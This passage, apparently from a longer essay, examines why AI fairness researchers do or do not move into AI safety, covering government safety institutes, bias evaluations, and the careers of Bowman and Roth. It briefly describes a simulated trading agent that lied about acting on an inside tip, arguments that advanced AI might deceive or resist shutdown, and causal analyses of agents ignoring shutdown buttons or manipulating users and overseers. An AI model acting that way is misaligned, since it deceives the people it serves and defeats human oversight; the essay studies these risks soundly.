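Senior scientists have since made the subject far more respectable. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns (Fortune, 2023). Lazar and colleagues noted that by the end of that month, only weeks after the laughter at the briefing, extinction risk had appeared in a White House strategy document. In October, well-known academics including Dawn Song, Pieter Abbeel and Gillian Hadfield co-wrote *Managing AI Risks* (2023). A doctoral student who wanted to work on loss of control could now point to eminent people who took it seriously. Krueger told the Canadian committee that 2023 had been a "watershed moment" and that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the warnings,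 because ChatGPT was impressing the same researchers in the same months.

Some of the stigma remained in AI ethics. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell whom Google fired), said in 2023 that discussion of existential risk was all speculation with "really no science". Häggström has noticed that ethics researchers often open their talks by ruling out science-fiction scenarios, sometimes with a joke about *The Terminator*. He speculates that the habit began as a way to appear level-headed. If he is right, an ethics researcher who starts studying such scenarios gives up one way that people in her field show they are serious.

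The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI may have made it harder for a fairness researcher to take up AI safety without losing standing. Company executives signed it, which reassured machine learning researchers that the subject was respectable but also confirmed many AI ethics critics' suspicion that it served the companies' interests. A fairness researcher who moved into AI safety after the statement might have been better received at NeurIPS than before, but less welcome at FAccT.

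### A threshold model

If the penalty for changing fields depends on what other people do, it can keep all researchers where they are even if they would all prefer to move. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 101 fairness researchers, each with 100 peers. By moving to AI safety, each would gain 5 units of whatever they care about, but lose 10 units multiplied by the share of their peers who have not moved. If *m* is the share of peers who have moved, the net gain from moving is 5 − 10(1 − *m*).

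| Peers who have already moved | Cost of moving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 |
| 25 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 75 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | +5 |

The first person to move would lose 5, so nobody does. Once half have moved, the next person breaks even, and everyone after that gains. If all 101 moved on the same day, each would be better off by 5. Krueger's statement worked roughly this way, because hundreds of signatures appeared together and nobody had to go first. Researchers can't easily coordinate job changes like that.

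A respected appointment could replace some of the early moves. Suppose an admired professor joins a safety institute and shifts opinion as much as 30 ordinary moves would. The next researcher would then face a cost of 7 and still lose 2 by moving, so the appointment would have no visible effect. If it counted for 60 moves, the cost would fall to 4 and everybody would follow.

A neutral label reduces the maximum penalty. If the researcher can describe her new work as "AI evaluation", some colleagues will see no reason to object. Suppose the maximum penalty falls from 10 to 6. The first mover still loses 1, but only 17 people have to move before the next one gains, instead of more than 50. If the label is combined with the professor whose example counts for 30 people, the penalty falls to 6 × 0.7 = 4.2. This is below the benefit of 5, so everyone moves, although neither change was enough by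 itself.

The title of Krueger's own post may be an example of such a label. According to Common Dreams, he is an assistant professor in "Robust, Reasoning, and Responsible AI" at the University of Montreal. Google used the term "responsible AI" for the work of several teams, including the one Gebru and Mitchell led. A fairness researcher could take a post with that title without alarming anyone. There is no sign that the university chose the name for this reason, and Krueger is open about his views, having also founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

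The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **People differ.** Someone for whom moving was worth 11 would go alone, and a few researchers do appear to have moved. The second person would then face a cost of 9.9, so if moving were worth only 9 to her, the chain would stop there.
- **Most people care about a small circle.** A researcher with ten close colleagues may need only five of them to move, whatever the rest of the field does.
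- **The new colleagues matter too.** If their low opinion of her old work costs her a further 2 however many others have moved, the break-even point rises from 50 peers to 70.
- **Her old colleagues may have a point.** The model treats their disapproval as a mere obstacle, but if all 101 left, nobody in the group would still be checking whether hiring systems discriminate.

The biggest assumption is that moving is worth 5 to the researcher before subtracting any loss of standing. If it were worth −1 because she finds her present subject more interesting, she would stay even if nobody thought less of her for leaving.

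### How many people are hostile?

Nearly everyone quoted above is prominent and outspoken, and most people who attend FAccT may not share their feelings. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in a paper for the 2024 AIES conference, describe AI ethics and AI safety as "two overlapping communities" and attribute some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter to one group of researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that open confrontation is rare in conference papers. One forum commenter complained that people pay too much attention to angry posts on Twitter, and said they had seen no evidence that most FAccT attendees were hostile.

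Thousands of people signed the letter about the Google dismissals, and a conference committee gave up a sponsor in response. But they were protesting how a company had treated two researchers, and some of them may have no objection to AI safety.

The objection is probably right about most attendees, but a few hostile people can still do real damage if they review a researcher's papers or sit on a hiring committee. If 10% of her field would hold the move against her, a randomly chosen committee of five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one such person. The other members might outvote that person, but in a close contest one strong opponent can be enough to keep her from being hired. The best-known critics have also held influential positions. Gebru co-founded FAccT, and both she and Mitchell helped run its programme in 2021. None of the published accounts suggests that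 either used such a position against someone who moved.

A researcher also acts on what she believes her colleagues think, which she may have learned mainly from the most vocal of them. She could stay in her field to avoid disapproval that few of them would feel. A survey could test this by asking FAccT attendees whether they would think less of a colleague who moved into AI safety, and what share of the other attendees they expect would. If 10% said they would, but the average guess was 50%, publishing the results might make researchers more willing to move than any argument about extinction would.

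## Government institutes and shared evaluation work

A fairness researcher who won't work for an AI company or take money from effective altruists could still move into AI safety by working for a government. Britain opened the first state institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. The researcher's old colleagues would have less reason to object to a job at such an institute, because taxpayers pay the salaries and a civil service job is weak evidence of what someone believes about the risk of extinction from AI.

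An institute can also let her move gradually. If it tests for both discrimination and loss of control, she can start with bias tests, get to know the people who test for dangerous capabilities, and help with their work before deciding whether to change her main research problem. She would also have access to models before release, which academics rarely get. At the summit where Britain launched its institute, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test models before release, whereas an outside auditor usually has to wait until the public can use them.

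These advantages last only as long as the institute's remit includes her subject, and a government can change the remit.

### What the British institute first tested

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding policy paper, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four subjects for testing: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems and loss of control. Societal impacts included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The department also suggested that staff might develop ways to check training data for bias, and promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

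The AI Safety Institute (2024) tested a language model for bias in career advice. Staff chose career advice because a biased recommendation could affect a user's later earnings. They wrote profiles of teenagers, varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, and asked the model to recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. Fairness researchers audit hiring software in much the same way.

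They also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models. The pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained, and some prompts for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

The institute presented its work on bias at the 2023 summit alongside demonstrations of hacking and of a simulated trading agent. The agent acted on an inside tip and often lied about it. The institute warned that none of the demonstrations was a robust evaluation. The 93% figure comes from one profile, which staff may have picked because the result was striking. Still, a researcher could do recognisable fairness research there under the name of AI safety.

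Hiring seems to have favoured people with experience at AI companies. In *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report, the institute's chair wrote that its main performance measure was its staff's total years of "frontier AI experience" (Hogarth, 2024). The total had grown from 150 to 168 in about two months. An academic's 15 years of auditing hiring software might not have counted towards it.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of the work on societal impacts. In October 2023 the institute had also announced Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's team on algorithmic ethics, as a research director. By February it had agreed with her to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so she could continue her other projects. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, left at the same time for academia and advocacy, so the institute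 was losing people from both sides.

Researchers who join the institute could also receive less academic credit, because the institute planned to publish only some of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests.

### Grants for work outside the institute

A researcher who wanted to stay at her university could apply to the institute for a grant instead. In May 2024 the government announced up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the risks of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The institute called the subject "systemic AI safety", meaning the risks to society as AI comes into use, beyond what any single model can do. The AI Safety Institute's call (2024) was open to researchers "in any field" and aimed partly to build a community of people working on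 the subject.

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. Gina Neff, a sociologist at Queen Mary University of London, won a grant to study how workplaces can counter the risks of AI. A team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin won one for "ethically informed socio-technical safety" in the public sector. Other projects dealt with privacy, misinformation and the use of AI in courts. These are familiar subjects in AI ethics. None of the project titles mentions extinction, bias or fairness, though a project on courts or hospitals could well examine bias and fairness.

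The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* were too small to change the direction of a research group. Twenty grants at the maximum of £200,000 would total £4 million, and winners had 12 months to spend the money, so a professor couldn't use a grant to support a doctoral student to the end of a thesis.

The institute has since paid for a larger programme on alignment. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026), a brief news item on a grant-search site, reports an average grant of £450,000 for projects in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. A fairness statistician might have the skills for such a project, but would have to switch to a different research problem to get the funding.

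### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start".

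Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, which listed discrimination among the subjects for testing. Kyle's claim could be true if the institute had already let its work on bias dwindle, but then the founding remit had failed before he changed it.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his own department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects against discrimination by AI. So the government was still working on bias, but it had separated the people doing that work from those testing the most advanced models. The two groups now work for different departments, since the AI Security Institute has become part of the Cabinet Office.

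The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said he was "deeply concerned". A fairness researcher who joined because of the founding paper would have had to change her subject or leave within about 15 months, so a three-year foundation grant would have been more secure.

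The new focus may also put off people who didn't object to the old one. Kyle created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and immigration. Someone who has long criticised police use of facial recognition might not want to work with the Home Office. In the same announcement, the government set out an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so a researcher who wants distance from AI companies could reasonably worry about the agreement.

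Other governments have continued to treat bias as part of AI safety. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Singapore published the results of its AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which tested four language models for cultural, racial and gender bias. Singapore Law Watch reports that a government agency ran the challenge with Humane Intelligence, an auditing organisation that Chowdhury co-founded.

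### Whether a broad definition invited the attack

The American institute began with a broad remit, which in March 2024 covered everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). A year later, after President Trump had taken office, Wired reported that the institute's new agreements with outside partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The government was also cutting federal research grants at the time.

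Some people had expected trouble. Shortly after Google's image generator caused an outcry by depicting America's founding fathers as Black, Albergotti reported on a panel discussion about the definition of AI safety at a committee that advises the White House. One attendee told him of a worry that a broad definition would mix political subjects such as content moderation with less political ones such as bioweapons, until conservatives came to regard all of AI safety as "woke AI".

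Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks to make fair loans were different problems, so they needed different names. He also guessed that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the term "AI safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". He gave no evidence for this, and people can favour a broad definition for other reasons, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do.

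Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that AI safety had always been broad and that the British had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. The British founding paper included discrimination, so her description fits it poorly, but it does fit what Britain did a year later.

When the predicted attack came, both governments kept the work on weapons and hacking and dropped the work on bias. Britain also kept loss of control, since Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves". A narrower definition of AI safety might therefore have spared researchers on extreme risks some trouble. Fairness researchers would probably have lost their place even under a separate name, because politicians objected to the work on bias. The National Science Foundation cancelled grants linked to diversity whether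 or not anyone had called the work AI safety.

Albergotti favoured separation, noting that the American agency for workplace safety isn't also responsible for discrimination or retraining. But an agency that investigates workplace discrimination can demand a company's records, whereas AI companies give early access to their newest models voluntarily and to very few testers. Without early access, a separate institute for fairness would have to test each model after millions of people had started using it.

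### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 summit also commissioned a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute helps run its secretariat. Roytburg and Miller cite the January 2025 edition as a sign that the divide between the fields has spread to policy. They claim that such reports focus on existential risk and ways of controlling AI, and contain little about bias and fairness.

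Readers can check this claim against the contents pages. The table gives the approximate number of pages on selected risks in that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and in the next one, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| Subject of section | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
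| Biological and chemical risks | 9 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |

Roytburg and Miller are wrong about the edition they cite, which gave almost as much space to bias as to loss of control, and more to the environment than to either. An interim version from 2024 had also covered bias, including discrimination against older job seekers.

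Their description fits the 2026 edition better, although that edition came out two months after they first released their study. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and acknowledge in a footnote that this leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They explain that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. This is a reasonable division of labour, but ethics researchers have already heard it from the organisers of the 2023 summit, who also left bias to other bodies.

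However, the 2026 edition also has sections on jobs, risks to human autonomy, and the use of AI for fraud and non-consensual intimate images, so it isn't a report on extinction. Bias no longer has its own section, though it can come up in any of these.

Several researchers known for work in AI ethics helped write the 2025 edition, including Hoda Heidari, who studies fairness; Emma Strubell, who has measured the energy used in training language models; and Deborah Raji, who had complained in 2023 about a distracting "sci-fi narrative". Nelson was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who refused to take the AI Impacts survey. Raji's involvement is good evidence that a public critic of the extinction scenarios would contribute to a document with "AI Safety" in its title, at least when it also covered present harms. None of the four people who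 wrote DAIR's statement against the pause letter was a writer or senior adviser for either edition.

Raji, Heidari and Strubell were not in the 2026 writing group, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh joined it and Nelson stayed on as an adviser. Some safety researchers left too, so the departures were not necessarily a protest. The group also had no section on bias to write, so it had less reason to recruit people who study bias.

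None of these contributors had to switch fields. A fairness researcher could help with eight pages on bias while a colleague wrote ten on loss of control, and neither would have to read the other's section. Working together on how to test AI systems requires more of both groups, because they have to agree on what counts as evidence.

### Who wrote the joint work on evaluation

In an influential early proposal, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that testing a model on its own was not enough. They proposed evaluating three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once its use is widespread. For example, if a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 2% of its answers, testers can measure that rate without involving any patients. But they need a study of users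 to find out whether people believe the advice, and health records to find out whether more of them end up in hospital.

Weidinger then wrote *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) with some of the best-known people in AI ethics, including Raji, Margaret Mitchell and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic was also a co-author. They drew on fields with longer experience of safety testing, such as aerospace and medicine, and argued that tests should reflect how systems perform in real use, that researchers should keep improving the tests, and that the field needs institutions and shared norms for testing. Google had fired Mitchell in 2021, and she had helped write the statement against the pause letter in 2023, but she still worked on the paper with employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

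Wallach led a related paper the same year arguing that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. Her co-authors include Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied the child welfare model in Allegheny County, and several other fairness researchers. The paper divides measurement into four levels: a broad concept, an exact definition of it, an instrument such as a set of questions, and the resulting score. Many errors can arise before the score is produced, and a tester who skips the exact definition may not notice them.

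Many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of probing that would reveal a flaw, so outside testers in both fields could lose their accounts or face legal action. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", a commitment by companies not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Raji signed an open letter in support.

A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has more than 30 authors, among them Nelson and Chowdhury. Others include Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song, who are known for research on attacking AI systems, and Markus Anderljung, who works on the governance of advanced AI. The paper proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept the reports and protect those who send them, and a way to pass a report to every developer whose system may share the flaw. People could use the same form to report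 that a model ranks women's applications lower or that it helps with hacking.

A common reporting system would suit both fields, but papers that bridge them have not paid equal attention to oversight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of 38 bridging papers from AI safety addressed oversight, compared with only one of 21 from AI ethics. The numbers are small, but still surprising given that FAccT has "accountability" in its name.

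### One bias test, two wordings

BBQ, a simple bias benchmark that Alicia Parrish and colleagues developed, illustrates both the statistics and the problem of construct validity. It consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. An item in the same style might read: "A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were waiting at the help desk. Who had forgotten their password?" The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that picks the older person has given a stereotyped answer.

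Suppose a tester gives a model 200 items like this, and it gives the stereotyped answer to 24 of them, or 12%. She rewords the instructions and the number falls to 16, or 8%. If she treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) = √0.000896 ≈ 0.030

The standard error of the difference is 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 3, or roughly −2 to +10 points. The new wording may have removed most of the stereotyped answers or made them slightly more common. The tester would need about 430 items for each wording for a 4-point gap to be statistically significant, and about 880 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

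If she used the same 200 items both times, the samples are not independent, and she can learn more by looking at which answers changed. Suppose 14 items drew a stereotyped answer under both wordings, 10 only under the old wording, and 2 only under the new one. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, which is just significant. If only 4 items had drawn a stereotyped answer both times, the split would be 20 to 12, which could easily be chance. The published totals would be 12% and 8% in either case, so testers should release the answers to individual items.

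Adding more items to the test would not show whether it measures the bias that matters. The table applies Wallach and colleagues' four levels to this test and to a dangerous-capabilities test that the AI Safety Institute ran on language models released between 2021 and 2023.

| Level | Bias test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Unfair treatment of social groups | Help with making a biological weapon |
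| Exact definition | Choosing the stereotyped person when the text gives no answer | Knowing microbiology |
| Instrument | 200 multiple-choice items | 101 questions |
| Score | 12% or 8% stereotyped answers | About 5% correct, rising to 60% |

The rise in microbiology scores is far too large to be chance. If the questions are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 45 to 65 points. But making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model could answer every question correctly without supplying any of them. The institute knew this and planned further studies to compare what people could do with a model and with ordinary tools such as web search.

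The bias test has much the same weakness. An employer who uses a model to rank job applicants never asks it questions like who forgot a password. A developer could train the model to answer "nobody can tell" whenever a question looks like a BBQ item, and the model might still rank older applicants lower. The institute's career advice test is closer to a decision that affects someone's life, but the teenagers in it were also invented, and staff wanted later tests to reflect how people really use these systems.

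A fairness researcher can therefore ask what would have to be true for either test's score to predict harm, though she would need a microbiologist's help to answer this for the second test.

### Side by side or together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence on whether researchers combine the two fields when they write about evaluation. They had a language model identify themes in the 163 papers that were not disengaged from the other field. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field.

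Ethics and safety papers can raise very similar objections about construct validity. One ethics paper in their sample argues that many benchmarks "do not have a clear definition of what they claim to measure". A safety paper argues that a method for detecting whether a model believes a statement may only detect features of the sentence, such as the word "not".

Work on evaluating and benchmarking AI was most common in papers that only set the two fields' concerns side by side. It appeared in 48 of the 72 such papers (67%), compared with 29 of the 59 that bridged the fields (49%) and 11 of the 32 that were confrontational (34%). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that developing a joint account of what evaluations can establish is probably the largest opportunity to bridge the fields, which implies that researchers have not yet produced one.

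The difference between 67% and 49% is weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points, and it is one of many comparisons, since the model labelled the papers with 94 codes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not check this part of the model's work against independent human judgement. It is safer to conclude that evaluation is a common subject in both kinds of paper than that it encourages researchers to keep the fields apart.

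The institutes and the 2025 International AI Safety Report are clearer cases of coexistence. Different teams or sections dealt with bias and with loss of control, so governments and editors could drop one without affecting the other. Longpre and colleagues' proposal for reporting flaws is closer to integration, because the system would be worse if it accepted only one kind of report. The papers by Weidinger and Wallach combine the two fields' methods more than they bring together their researchers, as most of their authors come from AI ethics or from teams that study the social effects of AI, and few are alignment researchers.

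Roytburg and Miller suggest a stricter form of integration, in which a model could pass a benchmark only by both resisting attacks and treating groups fairly. A filter might, for example, block 95% of requests for help with weapons but wrongly refuse 12% of harmless questions in African American English and only 4% of the same questions in standard English. A safety team looking only at the 95% would release this filter, even though a fairness team looking only at the refusals would reject it. Under a joint benchmark, the developer would have to reduce the gap in refusals without letting more dangerous requests through, and people from both fields would have to agree on how much of each failure to accept.

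A fairness researcher could work on that filter for years without changing fields, because her main question might still be whether it treats speakers of different dialects equally. But she would have safety researchers as co-authors, and would know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities if she later wanted to focus on that.

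## Researchers who crossed, and other reasons for staying

Samuel Bowman and Aaron Roth both worked on fairness before they took up alignment. Their careers show that a researcher can move from fairness to alignment and keep much the same methods, but neither clearly left AI ethics for AI safety, because Bowman was mainly a language-processing researcher and Roth still works on fairness. Deborah Raji and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have also worked with safety researchers, both contributing to an international safety report, but that doesn't require working on a new research problem.

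### Samuel Bowman

Bowman wrote his doctorate at Stanford on neural network models of text, then became a professor at New York University (NYU), where he helped develop BBQ, the test of stereotyped answers. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that language researchers were playing down what their systems could do. He thought this made it harder to deal with present harms, such as biased screening of job applicants, and to prepare for much larger effects later. When he shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, he called it an attempt to introduce his field to concerns about AI risk, because most of its active researchers seemed unaware of the arguments.

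In 2022 he started an alignment group at NYU and gave his reasons in *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, a post on an NYU website. (NLP is natural language processing.) He thought AI might match people at most kinds of reasoning and planning after another decade or so of progress. He argued that such a system might deceive people or seek power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can turn the system off. He therefore accepted the case for catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy provided some of his group's funding.

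Bowman expected some readers to be suspicious, and in one heading he asked whether he was "really just talking about" effective altruism, longtermism, cryptocurrency or colonising Mars. His answer for effective altruism was "a little, but not really". He had got to know people in the movement after Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable giving, inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI. They had drawn his attention to some of the ideas, but he thought people could reach the same conclusions without them.

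Bowman's circumstances made the move fairly easy. He wrote that alignment had many open problems that looked like research in NLP, already his specialty. He also probably had tenure before he announced the change, because his NYU page lists it directly below the new group and seems to run from newest to oldest. He spent a sabbatical at Anthropic and now works there on technical AI safety while on long-term leave from NYU.

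### Aaron Roth

Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has a longer record in fairness research. In 2018 he and three colleagues published a paper on "fairness gerrymandering", in which an algorithm looks fair to women and to Black people as groups but treats Black women unfairly. He also co-wrote *The Ethical Algorithm*, a popular book about building privacy and fairness into software. His CV from March 2025 lists his interests as machine learning with guarantees of privacy and fairness, learning theory, algorithms and game theory (Roth, 2025).

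By late 2026 Roth was teaching a course on the mathematics of alignment, but he still named privacy and fairness among his main interests on his university web page, *Aaron Roth*. Of the 20 newest papers he lists there, four have "alignment" in the title and six concern multicalibration or multiaccuracy, standards from fairness research for whether predictions are accurate across many overlapping groups. His list of selected papers includes one from FAccT, in 2022. Most of the others appeared at general conferences on machine learning and theory, both before and after he took up alignment.

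Roth used his background in game theory in one of the four alignment papers, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The paper describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each of which gives weight to the patient's health but also favours one company's drugs. Suppose drugs A, B and C would benefit the patient by 50, 40 and 20 points, and three models, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug, add 45 points to their sponsor's drug. Each model then ranks its sponsor's drug first, but the drugs' average scores across the three models are 65, 55 and 35, which puts them in the right order.

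Now suppose the doctor tests all the models and signs up for the one that serves her best. If the winning model recommends B, a change to A would raise the average score from 55 to 65. An average can rise only if at least one score rises, so at least one company would also prefer the doctor to choose A. That company can win her business by offering a model that recommends A. Competition therefore protects her even though no model matches her aims. It would not protect her if all three models favoured drug B, because the average would then favour B too.

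Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They assume that companies respond perfectly to each other and that the doctor makes the best possible use of the models' outputs. They also study users who all want the same thing, and suggest later work should consider users who differ.

The National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the paper. Roth also lists a post as a research scientist at Resolution. This is almost certainly the alignment organisation of that name, since it was recruiting theorists and included game theory among its subjects. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its leaders warn that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years and name Coefficient as their sole initial funder. Roth's page mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so his post doesn't show that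 he shares their view.

The first five rows of the table cover the components of switching, and the last row covers each man's stated view of existential risk.

| | Bowman | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Moved from evaluating language models, including for bias, to alignment | Added alignment to fairness and privacy |
| Method | Still runs experiments on language models | Still proves theorems |
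| Employer or funder | Moved from NYU to Anthropic; took Open Philanthropy money while at NYU | Kept his university post; added one at Resolution and money from AISI |
| Venue | Added the Alignment Forum to language-processing conferences | Stayed mostly at general conferences |
| Label | AI safety | Still includes fairness and privacy |
| Existential risk | Accepts the concern | States no view on his web page |

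Neither man changed his methods much, which suggests that people move most easily when their skills fit the new problem. Roth's case also shows that a fairness researcher can work on alignment without leaving that field or publicly endorsing the extinction scenarios.

### The people who don't appear

Studying only the researchers who changed fields can make the barrier look weaker than it is. Suppose 40 fairness researchers seriously consider moving. Of the 30 whose colleagues would disapprove, three move. Of the ten whose colleagues don't mind, six move. Someone who interviewed the nine who moved would find that most had met no disapproval, and might conclude that it hardly matters. But only 10% of the researchers with disapproving colleagues moved, compared with 60% of the others.

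Researchers who applied unsuccessfully for safety jobs, or who moved and came back, also have little reason to announce it. Bowman and Roth are both technical researchers with senior university posts. Their careers don't show whether a doctoral student could reasonably take the same risk, or whether a safety group would hire a sociologist. Their examples are mainly useful for disproving absolute claims, such as that nobody can work in both fields.

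### From counterfactual fairness to an agent's incentives

Fairness researchers and safety researchers both use causal models, which represent what affects what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used the same framework to ask whether an algorithm has an incentive to discriminate and whether an AI agent has an incentive to manipulate people.

They start from counterfactual fairness, a definition they credit to a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write D for the decision, *a* for the person's actual group, *a′* for another group and *pa* for the information the system saw. The definition requires, for every possible decision *d*:

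Pr(D with group set to *a′* = *d* | *pa*, *a*) = Pr(D = *d* | *pa*, *a*)

In their example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The system doesn't use race, but race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades. Suppose students from one school average 70 at university and those from another average 60, so an applicant from the second school is predicted to get 60. If the causal model implies that she would have attended the first school had she been of another race, the system is counterfactually unfair, because her prediction would then have been 70.

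A system could be unfair in this way by accident. Everitt and colleagues wanted to know when accuracy gives it a reason to be unfair. They say a variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy would react to some change in it. They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. An analyst can check whether one is possible with a diagram:

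1. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, including an arrow into the decision from everything the system observes.
2. Delete the arrows from observations that cannot improve the decision, given the others. In this example gender doesn't affect grades, so its arrow goes.
3. Look for a chain of arrows from the sensitive attribute to the decision.

The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so the system may have an incentive to respond to race, but it has none to respond to gender. The university could remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the system, though this would probably make its predictions less accurate. But race would then contain useful information that the system lacked, so it would use race, or something closely correlated with it, if it had access to either.

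The same test applies to a shutdown button, with the button in place of race and the agent's next action in place of the predicted grade. Here the designer *wants* a response incentive, because the agent should stop when someone presses the button. If the button gives the agent no information relevant to its score, step 2 deletes the arrow, and the agent can score perfectly while ignoring the button.

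Safety researchers also ask what an agent has reason to influence. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward when she clicks. Suppose she clicks on 10% of posts, but would click on 15% if angry posts changed her opinions. To isolate this effect, imagine that she sees the usual posts but holds the opinions that the angry ones would have given her. Let U be the reward, X her opinions and X(*d*) the opinions she would have after seeing posts *d*. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on her opinions if, under every optimal policy:

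E[U with X set to X(*d*) | *pa*] ≠ E[U | *pa*]

On the diagram, such an incentive is possible whenever a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward. The designer can break the chain by basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions. This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks and hasn't learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. The worry that an advanced system would manipulate its overseer to get a reward has the same structure, with the overseer's behaviour in place of the user's opinions.

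The method requires knowing the causal relationships, and a sociologist might object to drawing race as a single cause. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues consider one decision at a time and assume that the system finds an optimal policy, but real systems often don't.

A fairness researcher who already uses causal diagrams could apply them to shutdown buttons with little retraining. If she stays in her field, a lack of skills is unlikely to be the reason. It could be the reason for a colleague whose main method is fieldwork.

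### Explanations other than the divide

An AI ethics researcher may stay in her field because she thinks her present problem matters more. If so, she would turn down a safety project even if a neutral funder paid for it, her usual conference published it and nobody she knew would ever hear about it. If the divide were keeping her there, at least some of those changes should win her over. New evidence about the dangers that safety researchers study should also affect her decision if she is staying because of her priorities, even if the two communities remained just as hostile.

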